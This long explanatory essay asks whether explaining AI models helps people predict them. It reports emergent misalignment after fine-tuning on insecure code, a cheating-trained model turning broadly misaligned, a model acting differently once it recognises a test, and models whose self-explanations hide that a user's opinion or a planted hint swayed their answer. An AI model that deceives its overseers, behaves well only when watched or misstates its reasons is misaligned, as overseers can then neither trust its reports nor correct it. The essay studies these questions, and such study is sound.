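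Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, one of them code. The differences lay in much the same few directions, with 657 times the overlap expected by chance. Removing those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

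This is the strongest evidence so far that fine-tuning uses something already present, although it comes from a single model. But removing these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so there was no habit to spread. The result therefore doesn't show that the directions are specifically responsible for the spread from one topic to others.

### From explanation to forecast

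Nadaf also tried to forecast the effect by calculating, for each of 75 groups of test questions, how far the first adjustment of the weights would shift probability from a harmless answer to a harmful one. The calculated shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with those measured at points up to 375 steps into training.

Most of that correlation arose because some questions are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. The first step on ordinary, harmless conversation pushed towards the harmful answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code. When the models wrote their own answers, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned ones 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, against 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the same code with a harmless reason given for it. The original experiment would suggest the opposite order. Nadaf could forecast changes in probability but not how often a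 model would say something harmful, much as developers can forecast loss better than abilities.

A harder test would be to forecast the harmful answers themselves. Suppose researchers assemble twenty new sets of training data and keep the model, test questions and judge fixed. Before any training, a forecaster states the probability that each set will push the misalignment rate above 5%. If ten of the sets do, someone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, and a useful explanation should help the forecaster score clearly lower, which is better.

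Analogy could also beat that score, so the test has to include cases in which the explanation and the analogy lead to different predictions. Other teams have found that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice all cause the effect, so anyone can now guess that bad legal advice might too. By analogy, two sets of advice that look equally harmful to a reader should have similar effects, but if the persona account is right, their effects should differ when only one strengthens the toxic persona feature.

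We should also be able to use the explanation to predict how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. When OpenAI's researchers mixed good and bad examples, about 75% of the code had to be insecure to cause misalignment, whereas 25% was enough for bad medical advice. They learned these thresholds by training the models. Someone who could calculate the threshold for a new subject before training would understand the effect much better than anyone does now.

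Such an account could already be tested on existing results. OpenAI's team found that training a model to cheat on coding tasks made it more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Anthropic later trained a model in a more realistic setting where it could cheat, and Evans told 80,000 Hours that this model did become broadly misaligned. He also described models that Anthropic had trained, for internal safety tests, to answer every request, including harmful ones. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that the company had not intended.

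Evans's explanation is that helping with all kinds of bad activities probably gives a model a somewhat bad disposition. That sounds reasonable, but a forecaster using it would have expected broad misalignment in Betley's model trained to comply with harmful requests, which didn't show it. A forecaster would need an explanation that distinguishes those two cases and can be used to predict, before the next such model is trained, which one it will resemble.

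## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

To test a forecast of how a model will answer a changed question, researchers only have to ask the model that question. This takes much less work than testing a forecast about new training data, which requires training another model. Several teams have run thousands of the easier tests to find out whether an explanation makes the forecast more accurate.

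### The measure

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what a model would do if someone changed the input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader of that explanation should expect the model to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader.

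Chen's team tested how well people could predict GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers from the models' explanations of their own earlier answers. On yes-or-no questions, the answers people inferred from the explanations matched the models' real ones about 80% of the time. In one mismatch, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because few people in Morocco eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find there. Its explanation was true of Morocco but would lead people to predict the wrong second answer. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers.

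The 80% figure doesn't tell us how much the explanations helped, because an observer might have guessed many of the answers anyway. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already dealt with this by subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same subtraction, and also divide the result by the largest improvement that was possible:

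gain = *A*(with) − *A*(without)

normalised gain = (*A*(with) − *A*(without)) / (1 − *A*(without))

*A* is the share of the model's answers that the observer predicts correctly. Suppose a model answers that a 45-year-old man with chest pain doesn't have heart disease, and its explanation is that he is young for it. The observer must predict the model's answer for a 65-year-old with an otherwise identical record. Without the explanation she would probably predict the same answer again, but with it she predicts a diagnosis of heart disease. If the model does give that diagnosis, the explanation has turned a wrong prediction into a right one. If she predicts 70 of 100 such answers correctly without explanations and 78 with them, *A* rises by 8 percentage points. It could have risen by at most 30, so the normalised gain is 8/30, or about 27%.

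### Tools that read a model's activations

In many tests of this kind, researchers planted a hint in the prompt, so they knew in advance what might have swayed the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour whose causes nobody had planted. They took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30% of the time. It then ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each case, each time editing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses and checking whether the behaviour had become more or less common.

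One case involved Google's Gemma-3-27B and a short function, randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max" and adds "min". With 10 and 2 it gives numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

Gemma had apparently treated the two numbers as the limits of the range because of their names. Other edits supported this. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference. Adding a comment that explained what "max" and "min" did in the code only reduced the rate from 87% to 73%.

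Karvonen's team turned these experiments into claims that an observer could judge. Each claim was that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if the change was 15 points or less, and they dropped the cases in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counted as true. The false claims were also plausible, because they came from ideas the investigator had thought worth testing.

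The observer was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the original conversation and gave a probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. In separate runs, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times per claim. All three read Gemma's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
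- A sparse autoencoder splits the activation into separate concepts and lists the strongest, each with a label.

The score in the table is the chance that the observer gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The team repeated the test with two other companies' models as observers.

| What the observer could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
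|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation alone, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same when the team studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma. The team also had another model, Claude Fable 5, adjust each tool's instructions and settings overnight, and it found no version that helped.

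The tools did influence the observers. Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 8 to 16% of claims, depending on the tool, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the observer concluded that Gemma had produced the name because xqc is famous, and that changing the default would make no difference. The observer lowered its probability for the true claim from 56% to 32%.

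The descriptions in this case may have been right about what was active inside Gemma. But the observer needed to know whether the default setting had made the difference, and the tools' output almost never included this information. The team searched the autoencoder's descriptions for any statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims.

### Why the tools had helped before

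The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier tests known as auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk and an investigator tries to discover it. If the quirk is a secret word that the model must never say, the investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues argue that ordinary mistakes leave no such trace, because the cause is usually something in the prompt. The observer could see the word "max" but couldn't tell that it mattered more than everything else in the code.

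This result leaves open whether knowledge of a network's parts can help with prediction. The team allowed the tools to read activations but not to change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment itself. That ruled out the method Anthropic's researchers used when they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside a model to show what produced its answer. The test also covered only the input question. Because the tools describe the network's parts, they could have helped only if an observer could work out from those parts which features of the prompt mattered.

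Anyone who can query the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting the result. The team sees its test as practice for questions that no simple edit would settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. If a tool fails when researchers can check the answer, they have little reason to trust it on questions they can't check.

### Models' own explanations

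Mayne and colleagues got a much more encouraging result in February 2026. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The models had to decide, for example, whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would quit or whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two facts. Five AI models, including some of the 18, acted as observers.

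Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37% of the possible improvement. Averaged over all the models, the gain was largest for diabetes, at 43% of the possible improvement, and smallest for the moral dilemmas, at 6%.

However, for about 5 to 15% of the explanations, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

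The team also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 or Gemini 3, that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. Mayne's team takes the difference as evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models' explanations lack. If so, that information accounts for only a small part of the gain, because observers got most of it from explanations by models with no access to the workings of the one being explained.

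Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found much the same with questions about short passages of text. Reading the step-by-step reasoning of Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, raised an observer's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers to other questions by 24 points. But Llama's reasoning also raised the observer's accuracy in predicting two other models by an average of 18.2 points, nearly as much as the roughly 20 points from those models' own reasoning. Much of the gain must have come from information about the passage, which all three models had read, rather than anything specific to Llama.

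This may be why the encouraging result didn't carry over to the odd behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues collected. They gave the models' own explanations to five observers and found no gain. When a model judges a patient's record, its reasons are probably close to those any informed reader would give, but the usual reasons don't apply to an odd mistake. One model was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses and reasoned that it had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

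Longer answers are harder to test because nobody can predict the exact wording. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the points in GPT-4 Turbo's explanation appeared in its answer to a similar request. For news summaries 81 to 89% of them did, compared with only 51 to 59% for medical suggestions. The figure for summaries probably makes the explanations look more useful than they were, because anyone would expect a summary to mention the main event, and the team had no comparison without explanations.

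### Human observers

Most of the observers in these experiments were AI models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a test in which 28 human volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct guesses in 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 with the explanations.

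An explanation that makes people much more confident but hardly more accurate could be worse than no explanation for someone deciding how far to rely on a model. The volunteers' notes suggest how this happens. Some found a rule in the explanation that applied directly to the new question, and they did well. Others relied on a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to predict GPT-4's answer to a question about police officers incorrectly.

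AI observers gained far more in the same study, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions the volunteers answered, the AI observer agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. So we can't assume that an explanation that helps an AI observer will help a person.

### Training for better explanations

If explanations predict behaviour poorly, developers could try to train models to write better ones. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its written reasoning let a second model predict its answer to a changed version of the question. Some questions contained a planted hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the changed version left it out. The second model had to work out from the reasoning whether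 the hint had swayed the first.

The training made this much easier. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and said she thought it wasn't. The untrained model agreed with her. It mentioned her opinion in its reasoning but never said that her opinion had affected the answer. After training, the model first reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

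With planted hints the observer's score rose by 35 points, but on general questions it rose by only 2. The two figures use different scales. The second is ordinary accuracy, while the first combines two rates:

score = √(share of swayed answers detected × share of unswayed answers cleared)

The formula gives a score of zero to an observer who blames the hint every time, even though that observer would detect every swayed answer. A score of 35 points here is therefore not the same as 35 points of accuracy.

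Better explanations accounted for only some of the 2 points. In two of the four general datasets, training made the model's answers easier to predict whether or not the observer read its reasoning, but did not make its explanations more useful. In the other two, the reasoning's own contribution grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 in one and 3 in the other. The skill also transferred only weakly to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one, where the score improved by about 4 points.

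### What the measure assumes

Many of these researchers treat prediction as the test of a good explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) calls an explanation useful if it helps an outsider predict what the model will do on related inputs. Results based on this definition can't show whether explanation and prediction are separate or the same, because an explanation that doesn't improve prediction counts as a bad one, whatever it reveals about the model.

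Still, the definition makes sense, because predicting what happens when someone changes the input is close to answering Woodward's "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. A barometer reading predicts storms but would fail this test. Karvonen's experiments, which aimed to alter one thing at a time, are much closer to a test of explanation than a count of correct forecasts.

A false explanation can pass the test if the changed inputs are badly chosen. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants because of their postcode, but the bank tells them their incomes are too low. If most people in those postcodes are poor, an observer who believes the bank will predict most refusals correctly. Only a case where the two explanations predict different decisions, such as a rich applicant from one of those postcodes, would expose the mistake.

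An explanation can also raise the score by giving away the answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked AI observers to predict how a program would sort short texts, such as biographies by profession. They replaced the profession names with labels like "Class 0" so that the observers would have to learn from the explanations. The highest-scoring explanation only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon", which helped the observers guess without showing them anything about how the program decided.

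Hase and colleagues had proposed a partial remedy, which is to separate explanations that give away the answer from those that don't, calculate the gain in prediction accuracy for each group, and average the two. They don't consider giving away the answer a fault in itself, since human-written explanations did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

An explanation can be true without helping people predict a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, but an observer who can add will predict 95 without knowing that. Poché and colleagues found that AI observers often predict a program's answer by working out the right answer themselves. When the program's answers were half right and half wrong, an observer who always gave the right answer would have predicted 50% of them. On several datasets, observers with no explanation and no examples predicted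 more than 70%, presumably because they made many of the same mistakes as the program. This left little room for explanations to improve their predictions, except where the categories were easy to confuse.

To learn whether someone can predict a model without being able to explain it, or the reverse, researchers need a way to check an explanation that doesn't depend on how well it helps someone guess what the model will do. They can plant a hint, then remove it to see whether it affected the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to test two copies of Qwen3-8B that they had trained on results from the same pool of investigations. One copy had learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and the other had learned to explain its behaviour in words.

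Both copies then did a new task, in which a user asked whether someone had behaved badly and gave their own opinion. When removing the opinion would have changed the first copy's answer, it predicted the change 82% of the time. When removing the opinion would not have changed its answer, it wrongly predicted a change 9% of the time. The second copy, asked to explain its answers, cited the user's opinion in 84% of the first kind of case and 82% of the second, so its explanations gave almost no indication of whether the opinion had mattered.

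The first copy had an easier task because the question told it which part of the prompt to consider, while the second had to identify the cause. A far larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, did better after the same training in explanation. It named the opinion as the cause in 61% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 31% of those where it hadn't.

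## Why safety arguments run the two together

In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, tools that read a model's activations did not help observers predict its behaviour. Yet people who argue about AI safety often assume that a system can be predicted if it can be explained, and vice versa. Some conclude that a system is unpredictable because nobody can explain it. Others think a system doesn't need to be explained because it is predictable.

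### The argument and its missing step

The more common argument has three steps:

1. We cannot explain the system.
2. If we cannot explain a system, we cannot predict it.
3. So we cannot predict whether it will do harm.

Writers usually leave out step 2 and join the other two with "so" or "therefore". The missing step is equivalent to the claim that anyone who can predict a system can also explain it. This is close to the half of Hempel's thesis that he left open. Sailors before Newton are a counterexample, because they could predict the tides but not explain them.

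Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to check chest X-rays for pneumonia. Nobody there can explain its readings, but over 50,000 patients it has been wrong 3% of the time. The staff can forecast about 30 errors in the next thousand patients, as long as the patients and the equipment stay much the same. Step 2 is false here because the staff can predict from a track record. It would also be false if they could predict from a reliable pattern, such as a scaling law, or by running a copy of the system first.

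Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner. The old one printed a small mark on images taken at the bedside, where the sickest patients were, and the network may have learned to look for the mark instead of signs of disease. If so, the staff can't use the old error rate to predict the new one. Until somebody tests the network on images from the new scanner, they can predict its performance only if they know what it relies on. Step 2 is true in cases like this, where the conditions are new, nobody has been able to test the system in them, and nothing else limits what it might do.

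### The mirror image

The opposite argument also depends on its middle step:

1. We can predict the system.
2. The only use of an explanation is to help us predict.
3. So we do not need an explanation.

Step 2 holds for a passenger who only wants to know whether a self-driving car will arrive, if the car has driven those roads many times. It fails for the refused loan applicant, who wants a reason, and for an engineer, who has to find a fault before she can repair it. It also fails when the result people have learned to predict leaves out something they care about.

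In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) imagines a designer who tells a trading program to maximise profit and gives it share prices, news and a Twitter account. Within months it makes steady profits. It often retweets news articles before and after it trades, and it cancels some of its orders, but the designer doesn't know why it does either. Then the price of one share collapses while the program makes money, and investors sue, alleging false tweets and phantom orders. The designer could have predicted the program's profits fairly well from its record, but couldn't have told from that record whether it was earning them honestly.

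A passage in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a robot that fails to deliver a parcel. According to the passage, the key question is whether we could have anticipated the failure, not whether we can explain it afterwards. That is right for a customer choosing between the robot and a courier, but the robot's maker also needs to know whether it got stuck on a kerb or ran out of battery.

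*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats explainable AI as a neighbouring field with a different aim. It points out that forecasts have a practical advantage, because people can observe whether a forecast of success came true. A language model, by contrast, can write a human-sounding explanation that isn't the real reason for its output.

### How writers make the inference

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), includes the middle step, from unexplainable to unpredictable. According to the plan, experts often can't say what led a model to a particular answer, which "can make it hard to predict" what a system will do, and that in turn can make advanced AI difficult to use. The word "can" makes the middle step easy to accept, since a missing explanation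 does sometimes make prediction harder, but a hospital can't tell from this whether its own network is such a case.

Bathaee makes a similar link while arguing against strict liability, under which developers would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. He writes that as programs become more intelligent and "less transparent", their harmful effects become "less predictable". Because he mentions two changes at once, it is unclear which makes the effects harder to predict.

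Elsewhere, Bathaee distinguishes weak black boxes from strong ones, and presents both as idealisations. In a weak black box, an investigator can probe the system and roughly rank the variables by their importance to its decisions, which may give her a "limited and imprecise ability" to predict them. In a strong black box, even the ranking is impossible. But even a strong black box can have a track record, which an observer could use to forecast how often it will fail.

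In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei discusses AI systems that might take harmful actions their creators did not intend. He writes that our inability to understand these systems' internal mechanisms "means that we cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors". On its own, the sentence sounds like the general claim that people can't predict what they can't explain.

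The rest of the essay supports a narrower reading. "Such behaviors" are only the harmful, unintended ones, and one of Amodei's main worries is deceit. In a footnote, he compares looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. A good record is weak evidence about a system that may be hiding something, so it can't stand in for an explanation as it usually does. In another footnote, he separates the two limits, writing that a plant's exact shape is impossible to predict and hard to explain even after it has grown.

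Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a way for the US Department of Defense to decide whether an AI system is fit for use. They write that modern models often behave as "black boxes", which makes it difficult to predict their behaviour "in all scenarios". Few machines of any kind would meet that standard. They also write that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, a reason that doesn't depend on opacity.

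Kapusta and colleagues list the lack of explainability as a separate problem, partly because commanders may not trust advice without reasons and partly because it makes failures harder to diagnose. For unpredictability, they recommend testing across a wide range of scenarios, which does not require an explanation. Their framework therefore treats the two limits separately, except in one clause that joins them.

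Yampolskiy separates unpredictability from unexplainability in a footnote to his paper on unexplainability, but the title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, puts them side by side. He also ends his paper on unpredictability by quoting Bathaee's sentence among "similar conclusions". But the two conclusions have different grounds. Yampolskiy's proof depends on a system being more intelligent than the people predicting it, and would apply equally to a system whose workings were fully visible.

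### A shared source in complexity

People run the two limits together partly because the limits often have the same cause. According to Bathaee, neural networks are black boxes because each decision comes from thousands of neurons together, and no neuron holds a distinct part of it. He also describes the support vector machine, a program that sorts cases by drawing a boundary between them. To tell men from women by height and weight, it plots each person as a point and draws a line between the two groups. With three measurements the boundary is a flat surface, and with a thousand nobody can picture it. He concludes that people cannot visualise how the program decides or predict how it will treat new data.

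Being unable to picture the boundary doesn't make the program's answers unpredictable. If the boundary is straight, the program multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Anyone with the weights and a computer can do the same for a new person, whether there are two measurements or a thousand. They can also change one measurement and see whether the answer changes, which is the beginning of an explanation.

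Because complexity contributes to both limits, someone who has worked with many complex systems may reasonably expect to find them together. But removing one need not remove the other. Bathaee's own discussion of high-frequency trading includes an example. These programs trade within fractions of a second, mostly by rules that a person wrote, so an expert with the code could explain each trade. Yet people found it hard to predict the sudden crashes that occurred when many such programs reacted to one another.

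### Words with two meanings

Engineers call a device a black box if they can see what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. A black box in this sense can be perfectly predictable. Most people can't say how a pocket calculator works, but they know it will correctly add 36 and 59. Bathaee, however, defines the "Black Box Problem" as an inability to fully understand how an AI decides "and the inability to predict" its decisions. Readers who accept that definition make both claims whenever they call a system a black box, even if the evidence supports only one.

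"Understand" is just as ambiguous. A driver who says she doesn't understand her car may mean that she can't tell why it stalled this morning, or that she can't predict when it will stall next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* runs the two together when it says that "how and why" models behave in certain ways is difficult to predict. We can usually tell which claim a writer has evidence for by replacing "understand" first with "say why it did that" and then with "say what it will do".

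### From each output to harm

Yampolskiy's proof is about specific actions, but he concludes from it that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That follows only if we also assume that people who can't predict every action can't rule out a harmful one.

The premise is false for a chess program that can only move pieces on a screen. Its opponent can't predict its moves, but she can be sure that none of them will take money from her bank account. The premise is much more plausible for an agent with access to the bank's computers. Yampolskiy adds that people can still aim for safer AI, because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

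Knowing every output doesn't guarantee that people can predict harm either, as with the email filter that marks every message "not spam".

### From the makers to everybody

Bathaee argues that if even an AI's creator can't foresee its effects, "a reasonable person cannot either". He is discussing a legal test, but he is also making a claim about what people can know, which assumes that a system's makers are always in the best position to predict it. Other people may know more about what the system does, even though its makers know most about how they built it.

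In his trading example, the retweets surprised the designer. But an outsider who had followed the account for a month would have seen them appear around the program's trades and could have predicted more of them the next week. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets a broader test for such cases. The test is whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm, not just whether the designers could have.

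When a system's makers don't know something about it, the conclusion that nobody knows it is more reliable if the makers have tested the system thoroughly and nobody else has had access to it. This is often the case just before a company releases a new model.

### One remedy for both

People also have less reason to distinguish two problems if they expect the same research to solve both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes advanced AI systems as black boxes that even their developers can't fully understand. It also cites a national commission's warning that leaders will not adopt systems they see as unreliable or unpredictable. For both problems, it proposes interpretability research, the study of how networks work inside.

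In his 2025 essay, Amodei lists many possible benefits of interpretability. Developers might systematically block jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, instead of discovering each one by trial. Banks could put limits on a model's errors, and mortgage lenders could meet laws that require them to explain their decisions. Biologists could learn from models that predict protein sequences well but whose patterns give them little insight.

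The bank worried about errors needs better predictions, the mortgage lender needs explanations, and the biologists already have good predictions and want to know what lies behind them. Interpretability may eventually help all of them, but helping one wouldn't show that it had helped the others. Some remedies also address only one of the two problems. If the hospital with the new scanner tested its network on a thousand new images, it would have a new error rate but still no explanation.

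### Hindsight

After investigators explain an accident, people often feel that someone should have predicted it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) tested whether knowing how an event turned out makes it look more predictable than it was.

Students read a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group then estimated the probability of four outcomes without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence stating the outcome. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. All the groups were supposed to base their estimates on the account.

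The students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. A false report of a Gurkha victory also raised the estimate for that outcome, from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff ran six such experiments with four different stories, which allowed 24 comparisons. The estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

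The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to the account, the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. In another class, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Nobody had explained the result to them, and they seem to have made their own explanation by giving more weight to the facts that fitted it.

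In a follow-up, 80 students who had read an outcome tried to answer as if they didn't know it, and still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records one successful attempt to repeat the work, with 890 participants, and two later failures. So the size of the effect is uncertain, and the original figures may exaggerate it.

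If the bias is real, people who explain an AI failure will tend to think they could have predicted it. One referee who knew that training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment called the result unsurprising, but researchers who rated it before learning the outcome had found it highly surprising. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly writes that developers may recognise flaws in training as "obvious" only in retrospect.

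Hindsight bias makes events that people can explain look predictable. The common argument relies on a different claim, that events nobody can explain are unpredictable, which doesn't follow from the first. But people who often see explained events as foreseeable may come to treat "explainable" and "predictable" as the same thing, and then infer that what can't be explained can't be predicted.

### When only an explanation will do

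The best argument for treating the two limits together is that a system's track record may not help predict what it will do under new conditions. Amodei writes that developers who look inside a model can, in principle, deduce what it "might do in a hypothetical situation you can't directly test". He compares this to opening a watch that still ticks normally and finding a weakness that will stop it next month.

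He also gives a reason to distrust a long record of good behaviour in tests. In some of Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. When the company's researchers altered a test model's internal activity to make it treat the situation as real, it became more misaligned. The record may therefore show only how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

The hospital has the same difficulty. A record supports a forecast only if the new conditions resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Even 50,000 images from one scanner may not be enough to show that the network relies on the scanner's printed mark. Someone who knew this could predict trouble before the new scanner arrived.

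This defence supports a restricted version of the missing step, namely that if we cannot explain a system, we often cannot predict it in conditions unlike those we have observed it in. Even this version has exceptions. People who know what the chess program is connected to can rule out many kinds of harm from it in any conditions, without explaining any of its moves.

The watch analogy also makes the task look easier than it is. A watchmaker can predict a breakdown from a worn gear because watchmakers have seen many gears wear out. Researchers who find a pattern inside a model that seems related to deceit have seen much less of what such patterns lead to outside the laboratory. In the experiment on the test model, the researchers changed something inside the model and watched what it did. They couldn't have run this test without knowing something about the model's workings, but they learned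 the result by observing it, not by deducing it.

Amodei criticises people who argue from general incentives that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because developers have repeatedly found it hard to predict AI behaviour from first principles. An explanation based on a model's internals has the advantage that researchers can test it, for example by predicting what will happen when they alter the parts involved. The more of these predictions come true, the more reason researchers have to rely on the explanation in conditions they can't test.

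## What each limit does to risk assessment

Before a hospital lets a neural network read its chest X-rays, someone has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Kapusta and colleagues define risk as a combination of how likely a mishap is and how severe it would be. People usually assess risk by listing the hazards, estimating how likely each one is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be, and then deciding what to do.

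### From hazards to a decision

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Hospital staff can list many hazards, such as blurred images or a patient who moves during the scan, without knowing how the network works. Kapusta and colleagues suggest building a database of hazards common to AI systems, so that each team can learn from earlier failures. But some hazards arise from how the network itself works. For example, nobody is likely to list a new scanner as a hazard unless they suspect that the network relies on the mark printed by the old one.

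Estimating how likely each hazard is to cause harm is a kind of prediction, and in familiar conditions a record of past errors may be enough to make it.

The severity of the harm depends mostly on facts outside the network, such as what happens to a patient whose pneumonia goes untreated. But the cause of the errors matters if it makes them happen together. Suppose a hospital takes 100 X-rays a day and the network is wrong 3% of the time. It might make about three errors every day, or it might be right all year except on 11 days when a faulty scanner makes it misread every X-ray. Both patterns give about 1,100 errors a year. Doctors who check the worst cases might catch three errors a day, but they could hardly catch a hundred. A long record would eventually reveal the bad days, but someone who knew the cause could prepare for them.

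The hospital has to weigh the network's risk against its benefits and the alternatives, since no system is free of risk. Predictions are enough for the hospital to accept, reject or restrict the network. For example, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends a rejection rule, under which a system turns down any case whose estimated probability of harm is above a set limit. An explanation adds other options. An engineer who knows about the printed mark can crop it out of the images and retrain the network. A radiologist who sees that the network's answer came from the corner of the image can ignore that answer.

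### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it passes *n* tests without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that *p* is zero, but she can rule out any value of *p* that would have given such a clean result less than a 5% chance. The highest value she can't rule out is the one for which

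(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes n tests without a failure, statisticians use the rule of three to put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate. After 3,000 such tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. The actual number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests alone don't justify promising a lower limit.

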